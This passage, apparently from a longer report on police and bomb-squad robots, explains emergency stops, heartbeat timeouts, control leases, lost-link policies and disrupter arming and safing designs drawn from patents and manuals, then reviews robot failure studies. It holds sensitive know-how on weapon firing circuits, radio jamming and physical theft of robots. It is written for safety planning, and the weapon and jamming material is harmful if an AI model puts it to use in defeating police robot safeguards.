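| 1 | Off after a controlled halt | The robot sits, then its motors switch off |
| 2 | Stays on | The robot stands still and keeps its balance |

The choice of stop matters less for a tracked robot on a level floor. A PackBot or an Andros rests on its tracks whether or not its motors have power, so any of these stops leaves it upright. Spot needs its motors to keep its balance, so it collapses when they lose power.

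### A button on the robot and a button on the tablet

A hardware stop acts directly on an electrical circuit. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) describes an input for one on the robot's payload port, the socket for attachments. Two contacts there form a closed circuit, and opening it causes a Category 0 stop. The robot responds within 200 milliseconds and, on flat ground, comes to rest within a metre. A broken wire also opens the circuit and stops the robot. After any such stop, the robot will not start again until someone deliberately resets it.

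Boston Dynamics puts the probability of a dangerous failure in this stop function at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 909,000 hours. That is reassuring only if someone has connected a stop device to the port. The protective cap disables the function, so a robot sent out with only the cap on the port has no working hardware stop of this kind.

The manual describes an emergency-stop button as an optional extra. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, a help page for software that works with Spot, describes a physical button at the rear of the robot that cuts motor power. The two descriptions may refer to different hardware. A department can test its own robot in training to find out which description applies.

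Either way, an operator behind a cordon can't reach a button on the robot, and an officer who approached to press it could be shot. A radio receiver wired to the hardware input would let the operator open the circuit from a distance, but the stop would then depend on a radio link again.

The stop that a police operator can reach is usually on the tablet. This is a software stop: the tablet must send a message, the network must carry it and the robot must act on it. It works from hundreds of metres away, but a frozen tablet or a lost connection can block it. Designers therefore also make the robot stop when it no longer receives messages from the tablet.

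Boston Dynamics also warns users to trigger an emergency stop only when they can fully see the robot and its surroundings, because cutting the power could create a new hazard. It advises against using emergency stops routinely. This advice is harder to follow for a SWAT operator than for someone watching a robot in a factory, because the operator sees the house through the robot's own cameras and may not know that an officer has crouched beside the robot. For most problems, it is better for the operator to let go of the joystick or tell the robot to sit.

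### Proving that someone is still there

Spot's software stop relies on heartbeats, messages the controller sends repeatedly to show that it is still in contact. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes the procedure for programmers in three steps, which the tablet normally carries out without the operator noticing.

A controller first configures the robot by telling it how many endpoints to expect and giving each one a role and a timeout. An endpoint is a program or device that must stay in contact. Each endpoint then registers for its place in the configuration. In the simplest case, a single tablet configures the robot to expect one endpoint and then registers as that endpoint. Sending a new configuration erases the old registrations and cuts motor power, so nobody should change these settings while the robot is walking.

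The endpoints then have to check in. The robot sends a number, called a challenge, and the endpoint must return the number's ones' complement, which is the binary number with every 0 changed to 1 and every 1 changed to 0. For example, the correct response to 10110010 is 01001101. The robot replies with a new challenge for the next check-in. A wrong response does not reset the timeout. The first check-in always fails because the endpoint has not yet received a challenge, and programmers can ignore that error.

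The exchange shows that the program at the other end is still working, because a frozen tablet or a network that keeps delivering the same old message cannot give the right response to a new number. It does not prove identity, since anyone can flip ones and zeros. The robot uses passwords and encryption to check identity.

Each check-in also carries one of three stop levels. NONE allows the motors to have power but does not switch them on. SETTLE_THEN_CUT makes the robot try to halt and sit before the power goes off. CUT removes the power immediately, which drops the robot, so Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to use SETTLE_THEN_CUT where they can.

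The rule for the motors can be written in one line. With t as the present time, tᵢ as the time of endpoint i's last valid check-in and Tᵢ as its timeout, the service allows motor power only if

t − tᵢ < Tᵢ and levelᵢ = NONE, for every endpoint i.

The robot can move only while every endpoint permits it, so any one endpoint can stop it. A police team could give a supervisor a second tablet that can stop the robot but not drive it. The second tablet adds another link that can fail. If each tablet independently loses contact for longer than its timeout once every ten hours on average, the robot will make about two unwanted stops in ten hours instead of one.

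### How long is too long?

A heartbeat protects people only if the timeout is short. The main endpoint, whose messages the robot verifies in its firmware, can have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (18.2 hours). That is about twelve times Spot's typical battery life of 90 minutes, so a robot with the maximum setting would run out of power before the missing heartbeat stopped it.

If the robot is carrying out a long command when the link fails, it can travel up to v × T before the stop takes effect, where v is its speed and T is the timeout. At its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, Spot could travel 4.8 metres with a three-second timeout and 48 metres with a thirty-second one. A PackBot, which is faster, would travel almost eight metres in three seconds if its software kept following the last command.

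Boston Dynamics encourages programmers to make each movement command expire quickly and to keep resending it, so that the robot halts if the controlling program fails. This suits joystick driving, where the operator constantly sends new commands anyway. It provides less protection when the robot is walking a mapped route on a command meant to last for minutes.

Until version 3.2 of its software, Spot would not power its motors unless someone had set up the emergency-stop service. Since version 3.3 it can run without the service. Boston Dynamics has also built the Keepalive service, which replaces part of the emergency-stop service and allows a wider choice of responses to a lost link. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* record that Keepalive left beta testing in version 4.1.0 and that the robot, the tablet and Orbit, the company's fleet software, now use it.

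In the newer arrangement, registering an emergency-stop endpoint automatically creates a matching Keepalive policy, which lists actions and a time for each. A programmer can delete the policy, and the robot can operate without one. Knowing that Spot "has an emergency stop" is therefore of little use to a police chief without also knowing the timeout on the department's own robot, who can change it, and whether anyone has tested it by switching off the tablet while the robot is walking.

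### Taking control from someone else

Operators can stop a robot without agreeing on who is driving, but they need to agree before one of them takes it over, because two people steering at once could send it somewhere neither intended. Spot handles this with control leases, which are software tokens that show which controller may command it.

Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains how the robot compares leases. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and the robot accepts only commands sent with the newest one. Say the operator's tablet holds lease 7 when a program on a laptop takes over to run a mapped route and receives lease 8. If the operator now pushes the joystick, the tablet sends its command with lease 7, and the robot rejects it as out of date. To drive again, the operator has to take a new lease, number 9, after which the robot rejects commands from the laptop.

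The program can also delegate control. It might give the navigation software a sub-lease, [8, 1], and that software might pass control of the legs to another part of the system as [8, 1, 1]. The robot compares two leases from left to right, and the one with the higher number at the first difference takes priority, so [6, 1] takes priority over [5, 13]. When the operator takes lease 9, all the sub-leases under lease 8 lose their authority too.

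If the tablet has lost the lease, an operator in a hurry may push the joystick and get no response. Recovering the lease is a separate action, which operators should practise until they can do it without looking for the button. A tablet without the lease may still be able to stop the robot, because the emergency-stop service depends on registered endpoints and not on who holds the lease. When an automatic route goes wrong near a person, operators should probably stop the robot before taking over, except on stairs.

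A controller can acquire a lease when nobody owns it. It can also take one by force from an active owner, but Boston Dynamics reserves this for a person who knows what they are taking control from. For example, an officer who takes over the robot while its gripper is turning a door handle may not know that the handle has just moved.

The lease system does not take rank into account. If a sergeant and a bomb technician both have tablets with the right permissions, whoever took control last controls the robot. Aircraft crews solve a similar problem by announcing aloud who has the controls, and a police team with two tablets needs some equivalent. The log of lease numbers will show who was in command, but only afterwards.

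Programmers can split Spot's lease between the legs, the arm and the gripper, so in theory one technician could position the robot while another worked on the bag. Boston Dynamics recommends claiming the whole body in most cases. That seems wise for a bomb squad too, because Spot's arm and legs move together to keep it balanced, and one technician could shift the other's gripper by moving the legs.

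### Stale leases and handovers

A controller keeps its lease by sending regular signals. If the signals stop for long enough, the lease becomes stale and another controller can acquire it without force. If the first controller reconnects before another acquires the lease, the lease becomes fresh again and the first controller remains the owner.

A stale lease frees the controls for someone with a better signal, but does not in itself stop the robot. An officer at the front of a house might lose contact as Spot goes into the kitchen, while a colleague at the back door can still reach it. The colleague could take over within moments if their tablet is already set up and the robot has not yet shut down.

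Handovers can also remove protections without anyone noticing. A programmer can tie a lost-contact policy to a particular lease, and the robot then deletes the policy when it issues the next lease. Automatic return also works only for the user who was driving when they enabled it, according to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, and a second user who takes control has to enable it again. In a standoff as long as the 31-hour one in San Diego, operators would change shifts several times. A new operator might send the robot into a basement believing it will come back if it loses contact, when it will instead sit down where it is.

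### When the link goes quiet

By default, Spot sits three seconds after losing contact with its controller and turns off its motors after eight. It also sits and powers down when its battery is critically low, and cuts motor power when it detects that it is falling.

The Keepalive service lets a programmer replace the standard response with a timed sequence. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives this example:

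| Time since the last check-in | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Records the event in its log |
| 15 seconds | Starts walking back along its route |
| 25 seconds | Turns off its motors |
| 60 seconds | Turns itself off |

A check-in resets the timer to zero. If the tablet reconnects after 12 seconds, the only trace is an entry in the log.

The return begins at 15 seconds and the motors shut off at 25, so the robot has ten seconds to walk. It can cover at most 16 metres at its top speed of about 3.5 miles per hour (1.6 metres per second), or nine metres at its default setting of 0.9 metres per second. Turning around and getting past furniture would shorten both distances.

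Sixteen metres may be enough, because the robot only has to reach a place where it can reconnect to the tablet before its motors shut off. A few steps back could restore contact lost just after the robot turned a corner. But if a broken relay cut contact 60 metres into a tunnel, the robot would walk a quarter of the way back at best, then collapse in a place the operator had not chosen.

A squad can calculate how long the motors must stay on after the robot begins its return. The minimum is D/v seconds, where D is the distance the robot must walk to regain contact and v is its realistic speed. At 0.9 metres per second, walking 60 metres takes 67 seconds. At that speed, the robot would need about 100 seconds to walk all the way back to a bomb squad parked 300 feet from a device, the shortest distance that the technician in Police Magazine recommended.

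The last step in the example shuts down the robot's computers, so the operator can't reconnect even if the link recovers. If only the motors were off, the computers and cameras could still respond, and the operator might learn what had happened in the room. Spot can stand by for about three hours on a full battery with its motors off, so a squad that copied the 60-second shutdown could lose hours in which the signal might return. Boston Dynamics wrote the example to show programmers how policies work, not to advise police.

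The emergency-stop timeout can also cut a return short. Under the same policy but with a 20-second emergency-stop timeout, the robot would start back at 15 seconds and sit down five seconds later, after eight metres at most. Boston Dynamics tells users to keep this timeout as low as possible to limit how long the robot moves without supervision, but also warns that a strict timeout may not work well with automatic return. A department therefore has to choose between the risk of longer unsupervised movement and the risk that the robot stops before it gets back. If the robot carries a disrupter, the department also has to decide when the firing circuit is made safe.

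### Stay put, walk back or trail a cable

A big advantage of having a robot stay put when it fails is that everyone knows where it is. Officers can plan around it, and a person hiding in the house does not suddenly meet it coming down the hall. The drawback is that someone may have to fetch it, and the place may still be too dangerous for an officer, which is why the team sent the robot in.

Automatic return means nobody has to fetch the robot, but it walks unsupervised while nobody can see through its cameras. Boston Dynamics warns that a trapped robot may keep trying to get back until its battery runs low. A robot may also end up in a worse place than where it started if someone has closed a door or moved a sofa across its route.

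Users can set a maximum displacement, which limits the robot's straight-line distance from its starting point but not how far it walks. In a corridor that doubles back around a stairwell, for example, it could walk 25 metres while staying within ten metres of where it began.

Police have two further reasons to be cautious about automatic return. During a search, officers often move up behind the robot, so its route back may run through them. And a robot that loses contact while holding a suspicious package could carry it towards the people the robot was meant to protect. A bomb squad would be wise to switch automatic return off before the robot grips anything.

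The largest Andros can take its commands through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Because the cable carries light, concrete walls and radio jamming don't affect the signal. But the cable has to trail behind the robot, so it can catch on a table leg or jam under a door, and the robot may run over it on the way out. These drawbacks are worth accepting for a heavy tracked vehicle crossing a car park towards a van. Spot has a network socket, but it is poorly suited to towing a cable through a cluttered flat because its legs can trip on it.

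### Walls and jammers

Manufacturers usually quote a radio's range for a clear line of sight. In open space the received power falls with the square of the distance, so a wall that weakens the signal by L decibels reduces the range to 10^(−L/20) of the original. A loss of 20 decibels, which a thick concrete wall could cause, cuts a range of one kilometre to 100 metres, and a second such wall cuts it to 10 metres. This calculation is only approximate for real buildings, where signals also reflect along corridors and leak through windows, but losses of this size explain why a robot that responds well in the car park can lose contact two rooms inside.

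Spot's built-in radio uses ordinary Wi-Fi frequencies, which it may have to share with every router in an apartment block. A factory can add Wi-Fi equipment along a route that the robot walks every night, but police often have to work wherever an armed man is, such as an unfamiliar basement or concrete stairwell. They can place relay radios along the route, but then more equipment has to keep working.

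At a bomb scene, someone may be waiting to set off a device by radio, and a squad that jams radio signals to prevent this can also block its own robot. The squad then has to keep the robot's frequency clear of the jamming, alternate between jamming and driving, or control the robot by cable. The robot's lost-contact behaviour should match the method the squad chooses. If the squad plans to jam for five minutes, a robot that turns itself off after one minute without contact will be off when the jamming ends.

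### Where stopping does harm

Stopping Spot on stairs can be dangerous. Cutting its power halfway up may make it tip over and fall, and it weighs 40.5 kilograms with the arm attached. To avoid this during ordinary stops, including those caused by a lost signal or a low battery, Boston Dynamics has programmed the robot to try to leave the staircase before sitting down.

The robot may therefore respond to a stop by walking, and the manual warns that this movement overrides other commands. Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*, a reseller's summary, adds that the robot generally goes down unless it has already reached the top landing, and that users can opt out. Boston Dynamics tells people to keep off the stairs and at least two metres from the bottom, but officers searching a house are likely to be waiting at the foot of the stairs.

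If an operator sees trouble while a robot is on a staircase, stopping it can endanger the team. An ordinary stop may send the robot down towards them, and an emergency stop may make it fall on them. Letting the robot finish the stairs is often the best option, since Boston Dynamics says that interfering with its automatic stair climbing makes it less stable. The team can reduce the risk by staying off the stairs while the robot is using them.

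Unlike Spot, a tracked robot does not lose its balance without power, but it may still slide down a slope, depending on its brakes, its gearing and the grip of its tracks. A squad can test this in training by stopping the robot halfway up a flight of stairs with nobody below.

In a Category 0 stop, Spot's arm goes limp and collapses, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), so keeping hold of a package is harder still. The company designed it this way because a stiff arm could flail or prop the falling robot in an unstable position, but nobody can predict where the limp arm will end up. The manual tells users to assume a stop needs 1.2 metres of clear space at the front and rear and two metres at the sides.

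Those precautions make sense around factory equipment, but if a robot's arm goes limp while holding a bag that may contain a bomb, the bag goes down with it, even if the gripper stays closed. A bag that fell freely from one metre would hit the floor at about 4.4 metres per second. A lost link could have a similar result, because anything that turns off the robot's motors also turns off the arm's.

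Other arms behave differently. The emergency stop on the Core, a factory arm described in Standard Bots' *Safety*, slows the arm in a controlled way, cuts the power and engages brakes, which can hold the arm's load without power. When a robot is handling a suspicious package, a stop that keeps the arm still, through either brakes or live motors, is clearly preferable to one that lets go of everything, even though the latter is more thorough.

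The arm manual also prohibits transporting hazardous materials and use in homes. Boston Dynamics markets Spot to bomb squads and SWAT teams, who do both. Police customers may have separate terms. But the general manual's clearances are based on ordinary objects in a controlled workplace, so a bomb squad has to assess for itself what a dropped package could do.

A robot stopping in a doorway is a less dramatic case, but probably a more common one. It may block the officers' way in or a hostage's way out, or hold open a door that the team wants closed. Most people could step over Spot, which is only 19 centimetres high when it sits, but an Andros FX is a 454-kilogram obstacle. If the link to it has also failed, the team may need another entrance.

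An operator can lower the risk by checking the signal before the robot enters a doorway and then driving it through without pausing. A lost-contact policy could also have the robot back up a metre or two before shutting down, if its route is clear. The automatic return would have to work in a small space, so it is worth testing with a real door first.

### The delivery robot that would not turn round

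On June 15, 2026, a DoorDash robot on its way to deliver a meal drove into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona, where a SWAT team was investigating a possible weapons incident. The robot, called Dot, weighs 350 pounds and can reach 20 miles per hour, according to *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025).

During a SWAT operation in Arizona, officers repeatedly ordered a DoorDash delivery robot to turn around, but it continued towards the police perimeter, according to *Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* on Officer.com. Prada (2026) writes in *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* that the robot was still there when the team set off a flash-bang. Geo News (2026) reported that no operator was at the scene, so police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to take the robot away in a truck.

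In a statement quoted by Moritz, a legal writer at FindLaw, DoorDash said that the robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting safely while the authorities managed the scene. This does not necessarily contradict the officers' experience, because the robot may have ignored their first orders and stopped later. The reports give no timeline showing how long it kept moving.

Even on DoorDash's account, stopping was the wrong outcome for the people present, who wanted the robot to leave the cordon. Halting is a reasonable default for a delivery robot that meets something unexpected on a pavement, where the worst result is a late meal. The officers needed a way to move the robot, but the only people who could provide one were elsewhere.

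Police robots have the same limitation in a less obvious form. If an officer in a hallway shouts at Spot to back up, it will move only if the operator hears the shout over the radio or through the robot's microphone and acts on it. The operator controls the robot from a tablet and may be across the street. Teams that move with a robot therefore need a direct voice channel to its operator, and everyone near it should know where its physical stop is, if it has one.

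For a delivery robot, a phone number on the side and a remote operator who can answer the police quickly would have solved most of what went wrong in Chandler. A police robot, however, can't obey everyone around it, because any control given to bystanders would also be available to a gunman. If it turned around for anyone who shouted at it, it would turn around for him too, and he could press a stop button on its back to stop it filming him.

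### Keeping strangers off the controls

Police should keep control of their robot even when someone else tries to take it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) describes the main defences. Users need an account to drive the robot or see through its cameras. Encryption protects the commands and video. The robot's core software must carry the company's digital signature to run, which makes it harder for an intruder to change how the robot works.

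These are the right kinds of protection, but the description comes from the manufacturer. The company says it tests its own software for security flaws, which is useful but is not the same as an independent test. It designed the robot to resist all purely remote attacks in its threat model, but only "most" attacks by someone who can touch the machine.

The security weaknesses that a police department can do most about are ordinary ones, such as officers sharing a password or leaving the factory-set one in place. The department also decides when to install updates, and delaying an update leaves the robot with any flaws it would have fixed. Attachments from other suppliers bring their own software. Boston Dynamics can encourage those suppliers to meet its standards, but it leaves the customer to judge the whole system, so a bomb squad that adds a radio, a camera and a disrupter to its robot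 has to consider the security of each.

Encryption does not prevent jamming. Someone who cannot read or forge the operator's commands may still be able to block them with radio interference, and the robot will then do whatever its lost-contact policy specifies. This is another reason to choose a behaviour that is harmless at any point in the call, since a hostile person might be able to control when contact is lost.

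In a standoff, the easiest way to take a robot is to pick it up. A base Spot is light enough for an adult to drag into another room, and Boston Dynamics acknowledges that the robot cannot stop someone from stealing it. Spot encrypts its internal storage with keys unique to each robot, so any video stored there should be hard to read, although the company concedes that someone with unlimited time might find a way in. A department that loses a robot should change any passwords it shared with the department's other robots before sending in another.

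## Controlling what the robot fires

Designers let a robot's wheels respond to one push of a joystick but require several separate actions before its firing circuit will work. An operator can usually back a robot out of the wrong room, but nobody can take back a shot, and a disrupter may set off the bomb it was meant to break apart. The safe response to trouble is also simpler for a firing circuit. A robot that loses contact with its operator may have to keep moving to get off a staircase, but its firing circuit should almost always be made unable to fire, a step that bomb technicians call safing.

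Some of the most detailed public descriptions of this logic come from Foster-Miller, the Massachusetts company behind the Talon, a tracked robot that the military uses to inspect roadside bombs. In the patent application *Safe and arm system for a robot*, Deguire, Wells and colleagues (2008) identify three points at which a robot might fire by accident: when someone connects the munition, while the robot drives to its target, and when it returns. The return is a risk because, if a disrupter has failed to fire, the robot brings it back still loaded to the people who sent it.

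### From safe to fired

The Foster-Miller panel has a key switch, an arm switch and a fire switch. The key selects one of two separate firing outputs, called channels, so a robot can carry two devices and fire only one.

| State | What the operator does | What the system requires or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sets all three switches to safe | Checks the switches when it powers up and will not continue if one is out of place |
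| Channel selected | Turns the key to a channel | Robot confirms the channel and a light comes on |
| Armed | Lifts a cover and pushes the arm switch | Robot confirms that it is armed and another light comes on |
| Firing | Lifts another cover and holds the fire switch for one second | Robot reports that it is firing |
| Fired and safe | Resets the switches before any further shot | Robot reports that it has fired and returned to safe |

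The lights show what the robot has reported. If a technician turns the key but the radio command never reaches the robot, the light stays off. If the robot doesn't reply within a set time, the panel signals an error.

Any step out of order returns the system to safe. If the technician pushes the arm switch before the channel light comes on, the lights flash and the sequence has to start again. If the technician lets go of the fire switch too early, or brushes it by mistake, the robot does not fire but stays armed.

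The technician can make the firing system safe with one action, by turning back the key, switching off the arm switch, or closing the cover over the arm switch, which mechanically pushes it off. Making the system safe is deliberately easier than firing it. This is sensible because doing so unnecessarily delays the squad by a few seconds, while an unnecessary shot could do much more harm.

The unit on the robot has a red light that is off when the circuit is safe, so a dead lamp would make an unsafe circuit look safe. Deguire and colleagues added a button to test the lamp. The status light on the operator's panel instead stays lit while the circuit is safe. This is better for anyone about to walk up to the robot, because a dead lamp then causes a false alarm.

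### A stop link that reaches further

All these switches send their commands over one radio link. Foster-Miller added a separate link in a design for a Talon carrying a machine gun. Morin, Deguire and colleagues (2011) describe the design in a patent, *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method*, and give safety concerns as the main reason the military had not yet deployed such a robot. The design is military, but its treatment of lost contact applies equally well to a disrupter.

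The operator drives the robot and fires its weapon over the main link, which also carries the command from a stop switch. A separate handset has a kill switch and communicates with a module that can cut the robot's power. The handset has its own battery and uses its own radio protocol. Both links rely on heartbeats, which are signals sent at regular intervals to show that the link is working. If either signal disappears or becomes too corrupted to use, the robot can no longer fire.

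The kill switch has a longer range than the driving controls. If its range were shorter, an operator could drive an armed robot out of its reach and not find out until they pressed the switch.

Some illustrative figures show what the extra link gains and costs. Suppose each link fails to deliver a stop command once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent. Both then fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if each link also drops out on 5% of calls, the chance that at least one of them interrupts the call is

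1 − 0.95² = 0.0975,

or almost one call in ten. For a bomb squad, this is usually a good exchange, because the interruption only means arming again.

A concrete wall or a jammer could block both links at once. The design handles this well, because losing the signal on either link is enough to disable firing. After a loss of contact on the driving link, the gun stays safe even when the signal returns, until the operator resets the first arming switch.

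Morin and colleagues explain that the kill switch typically just cuts the robot's power, although it could also push the gun's mechanical safety catch to "on". If the operator had already armed the gun, the catch stays off. The circuit can't pull the trigger without power, but an officer who goes to collect the robot will find a loaded gun with its catch off. Cutting the power also turns off the cameras and status messages that would have warned the officer.

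The stop switch does engage the catch, so an operator whose driving link still works should use it first and keep the kill switch for a robot that does not respond. Cutting the power also makes a legged robot collapse, which may leave a loaded disrupter on its back or arm pointing in a new direction.

### A key that fits one robot

iRobot, which developed the PackBot, concentrated on making sure that a firing command came from the right person and went to the right robot. In the patent by Rudakevych, Ciholas and Pack (2013), in *Remote digital firing system*, the robot writes a code onto a physical key, which the operator then plugs into the operator control unit. The firing circuit accepts only encrypted commands that match that key. Each command also contains a one-time value, which should stop someone from recording a valid command and sending it again.

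When two robots are at a scene, the key prevents a technician from firing the wrong robot's disrupter. It can also protect the person who loads the disrupter. If that person takes the key along, nobody at the console can arm the robot during loading, unless a spare key is available.

Rudakevych and colleagues also considered how to fire an ordinary gun from a robot. Their design keeps the gun's safety catch on until the fire command arrives. The mechanism then releases the catch, waits for it to move clear, fires the gun, and lets the catch return to safe. They rejected the easier option of permanently disabling the catch and relying on the electronics, because jolts from driving could set the gun off.

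The safety catch on Foster-Miller's gun comes off earlier, when the operator turns the first arming switch. That gives the operator time to see a confirmation before firing, but it may leave the catch off for several minutes. The iRobot mechanism can default to safe after a power failure or an emergency stop, situations that the Foster-Miller kill switch handles less well.

### What current robots have

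A patent shows what an inventor proposed, which may differ from what a company sells. Manuals and safety standards are a better guide to what police use, but few manufacturers publish details of their firing systems.

ReconRobotics' *Modular Mission Payload (MMP) User Manual* (2023) describes attachments for the throwable Throwbot 2, including a strobe light and buzzer for distracting someone in a room. To prevent accidental activation, the operator has to hold down an arm button on the side of the controller while pressing another on the front. Releasing either button stops the light and noise. The device is much milder than a disrupter, and releasing a button can't stop a shot that has already been fired, but it is an example of a product police can buy that requires two separate actions to activate.

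The attachment also has its own radio link, which the operator must pair with the controller. Plugging the attachment into a different robot cancels the pairing. ReconRobotics tells users to check the pairing and test the attachment before a mission.

The closest thing to a current standard for weapons is a military one, the US Department of Defense's guide to the safe design of unmanned systems (DoD, 2021). It recommends much of what the Foster-Miller patents contain. Firing should require at least two different messages in the right order, each produced by a separate action of the controller. No single failure should be able to cause a serious accident. The robot should return to a safe state if it loses contact for a set time, and the operator should be able to abort.

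The guide advises military buyers and does not bind police. It recommends against letting AI control firing circuits, but it allows some weapons to fire on criteria that a person has set in advance. A police bomb squad has no obvious need for that exception.

DoD's recommendation to load and energise weapons as late as possible only partly fits bomb disposal, because a squad usually sends the robot out with its disrupter already loaded. GICHD recommends preparing every disrupter on board, so that a robot with two can fire either. The squad can still leave the firing circuit unpowered until the robot is in position. Loading two disrupters also makes it more important to select the right channel.

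Spot's disrupter equipment is newer, but there is less public information about its safeguards. Boston Dynamics' brochure *Spot for Bomb Disposal* describes a kit from the company ELP that mounts on the robot's back or gripper. A laser shows the technician where the disrupter is pointing, the tablet displays the distance to the target, and an integrated radio system fires the shot. The brochure does not describe an arming sequence or specify whether the robot's emergency stop makes the disrupter safe. It may not, because the kit has its own radio firing system. A squad should get the supplier's answer in writing, then test it with an unloaded disrupter.

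Enforce Tac's trade-fair listing *Spot X-DiS* includes "automatic target recognition" among the key features of Spot's disrupter attachment. If this means that software marks a likely aiming point and a technician decides whether to use it, the technician still controls the shot. But the marker may discourage the technician from checking whether it is on the right part of a suspect bag.

### Four ways a shot can go wrong

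A slipped finger is the easiest mistake to guard against. Under the Foster-Miller logic, firing requires the operator to turn a key, lift two covers and operate the switches in order, which one accidental movement cannot do. Even when the circuit is armed, a brief touch on the fire switch has no effect. The protection is weakest if a technician leaves the robot armed with the last cover open, so the technician should wait to arm it until the squad is ready to fire.

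A radio dropout should also leave the weapon safe. If contact fails during arming, the missing confirmation stops the sequence, and if it fails afterwards, the heartbeat logic makes the weapon safe. A delayed command is more troublesome. Suppose a technician sends the command to fire, nothing happens, and a colleague drives the robot forward to check the connection. If the network then delivers the old command, the disrupter may fire at something else. DoD suggests having safety-critical commands expire after a limited time, so that the robot would discard any that arrive too late.

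Morin and colleagues' robot sends video and commands over different radios, so the operator could be looking at a frozen image while the firing link still works. None of the switches would detect this. A visible clock on the video would help, and DoD similarly recommends time stamps on the sensor data used for selecting targets.

Deguire and colleagues' design guards against a failed component by having three processors each control a different part of the firing process. The processors check one another, and all three are needed to fire a shot. Deguire and colleagues state that no single failure can make the system unsafe, but their application contains no test results to support this.

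The benefit depends on the processors failing separately. As an illustration, suppose each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.001³ = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. But if even one in twenty of those failures has a cause that affects all three processors, such as the same software error, the chance rises to about 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. Adding a fourth processor with the same software would barely change that figure. This is why DoD warns about common causes as well as single failures.

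These safeguards don't help when a technician deliberately fires at the wrong object. Suppose a squad X-rays one of two black bags in an office lobby, then moves the robot to get a better angle and lines up the disrupter on the other bag. The technician turns the right key, waits for each light and holds the switch for a full second. The robot works as designed, but it destroys a laptop and leaves the dangerous bag intact. An accurate laser doesn't prevent this mistake, because it only helps the robot hit the bag the technician has chosen.

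Protection against an operator's mistake has to come from another person. DoD gives the example of an operator who mistakenly asks for permission to fire on friendly forces and a commander who recognises them and refuses. In a bomb squad, a second technician could confirm which object the disrupter is aimed at before anyone arms it, because one second on the fire switch is far too short for a colleague to notice a mistake and object.

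A second opinion is less useful if both people rely on the same misleading picture. The second technician would do better to compare the aim with the X-ray and with the cleaner's description of where the bag was. A squad facing a bomb with a timer may skip this check to save time, but it needn't take longer than a sentence or two over the radio.

### Payloads outside the built-in circuit

Squads sometimes have good reason not to fire from the robot itself. Some robots have no firing circuit, and firing from the robot may damage it. For these cases, GICHD describes dragging a firing cable to the target or using a separate remote firing device. Both techniques are established, and the separate device may have good safeguards.

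An iRobot accessories catalogue includes a cable spool that lets a PackBot put down a charge, back away and fire it through the robot's keyed firing circuit, keeping the built-in protection. According to the catalogue, some PackBots could not fire disrupters as originally configured and needed adapting, so a squad can't assume that two similar-looking robots have the same equipment.

The protection disappears when the squad attaches a payload that isn't connected to the robot's circuit. The stop switch may halt the robot without affecting what it carries. A lost-contact policy may make the robot sit down while the payload stays live. If the panel displays "safe" because its own circuit is safe, an officer could wrongly think the payload is safe too.

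The squad is also using equipment that no one has tested together. A robot and a firing device may each work well alone but interfere with each other's radio signals, or the arm may pull a connection loose as it moves. DoD advises assessing the safety of reused and off-the-shelf items as part of the complete system. This assessment is hardest to do in an emergency, when police are most likely to improvise, as they did with the explosive in Dallas.

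A squad that thinks it may need a separate firing device can choose one beforehand and practise with an inert payload. The exercise should include switching off the radio halfway through and checking whether the device goes safe. On a real call, the squad would also need to name one person to control the device, and tell the robot's operator not to move the robot until that person confirms the device is safe.

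## How often the robots fail, and in what ways

A bomb squad can plan its stop commands and firing sequence carefully and still arrive with a robot that will not start. Engineers describe how far they can depend on a machine with a few standard measures. Reliability is the chance that it works without failing for a given time under given conditions. Mean time between failures, or MTBF, is its average operating time from one failure to the next. Availability is the share of the time for which it is ready to use:

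A = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

A robot that runs for 24 hours between failures, on average, and takes eight hours to repair has an availability of 24/32, or 75%. The formula suits a factory machine that runs all day, but a police robot sits unused in a van most of the time. If it works five hours a week, it will break down about every five weeks. A one-day repair would hardly matter, but a two-week wait for a spare part would put the robot out of service for two weeks in every seven.

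### Field studies from the early 2000s

Robin Murphy, who described the history of police robots to Kelly, counted robot failures with Jennifer Carlson at the University of South Florida in the early 2000s. *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covered 13 robots from three manufacturers. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) extended the work to 15 robots and a third year. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) in military and search-and-rescue work. One study covered the rescue effort at the World Trade Center, and eight were field tests run from Fort Leonard Wood, a US Army base.

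| Study | Data | MTBF | Availability | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and Murphy, 2003 | 13 robots, two years | 8 hours | Under 50% | Platform 42% (field robots); control system 29% |
| Carlson and colleagues, 2004 | 15 robots, three years | 24 hours | 54% | Control system 32%, then the platform |
| Carlson and Murphy, 2005 | 15 models, ten studies | 6–20 hours | – | Effectors 50% in one study; control system 54% in another |

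The platform is the robot's body and running gear. Effectors are the parts that act on the world, such as tracks, wheels and grippers. The control system includes the onboard computer and its software. Carlson and Murphy also listed short radio range, too little bandwidth for video, and platforms suited to only a narrow range of conditions as common causes of failure.

The three rows overlap, since the 2005 paper also includes a study of 13 robots over two years, apparently the same robots as in 2003. The rise from 8 to 24 hours doesn't prove that robots became three times as reliable. Carlson and colleagues warned that the times between failures varied so widely that their averages could not reliably predict future ones. If they used the standard formula, an availability of 54% and an MTBF of 24 hours imply an average repair time of about 20 hours, far longer than most standoffs.

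The result also depends on what counts as a failure. If the video freezes for ten seconds and comes back, one researcher may count it and another may not. In her master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) attributes the range of 6 to 20 hours to such differences in criteria.

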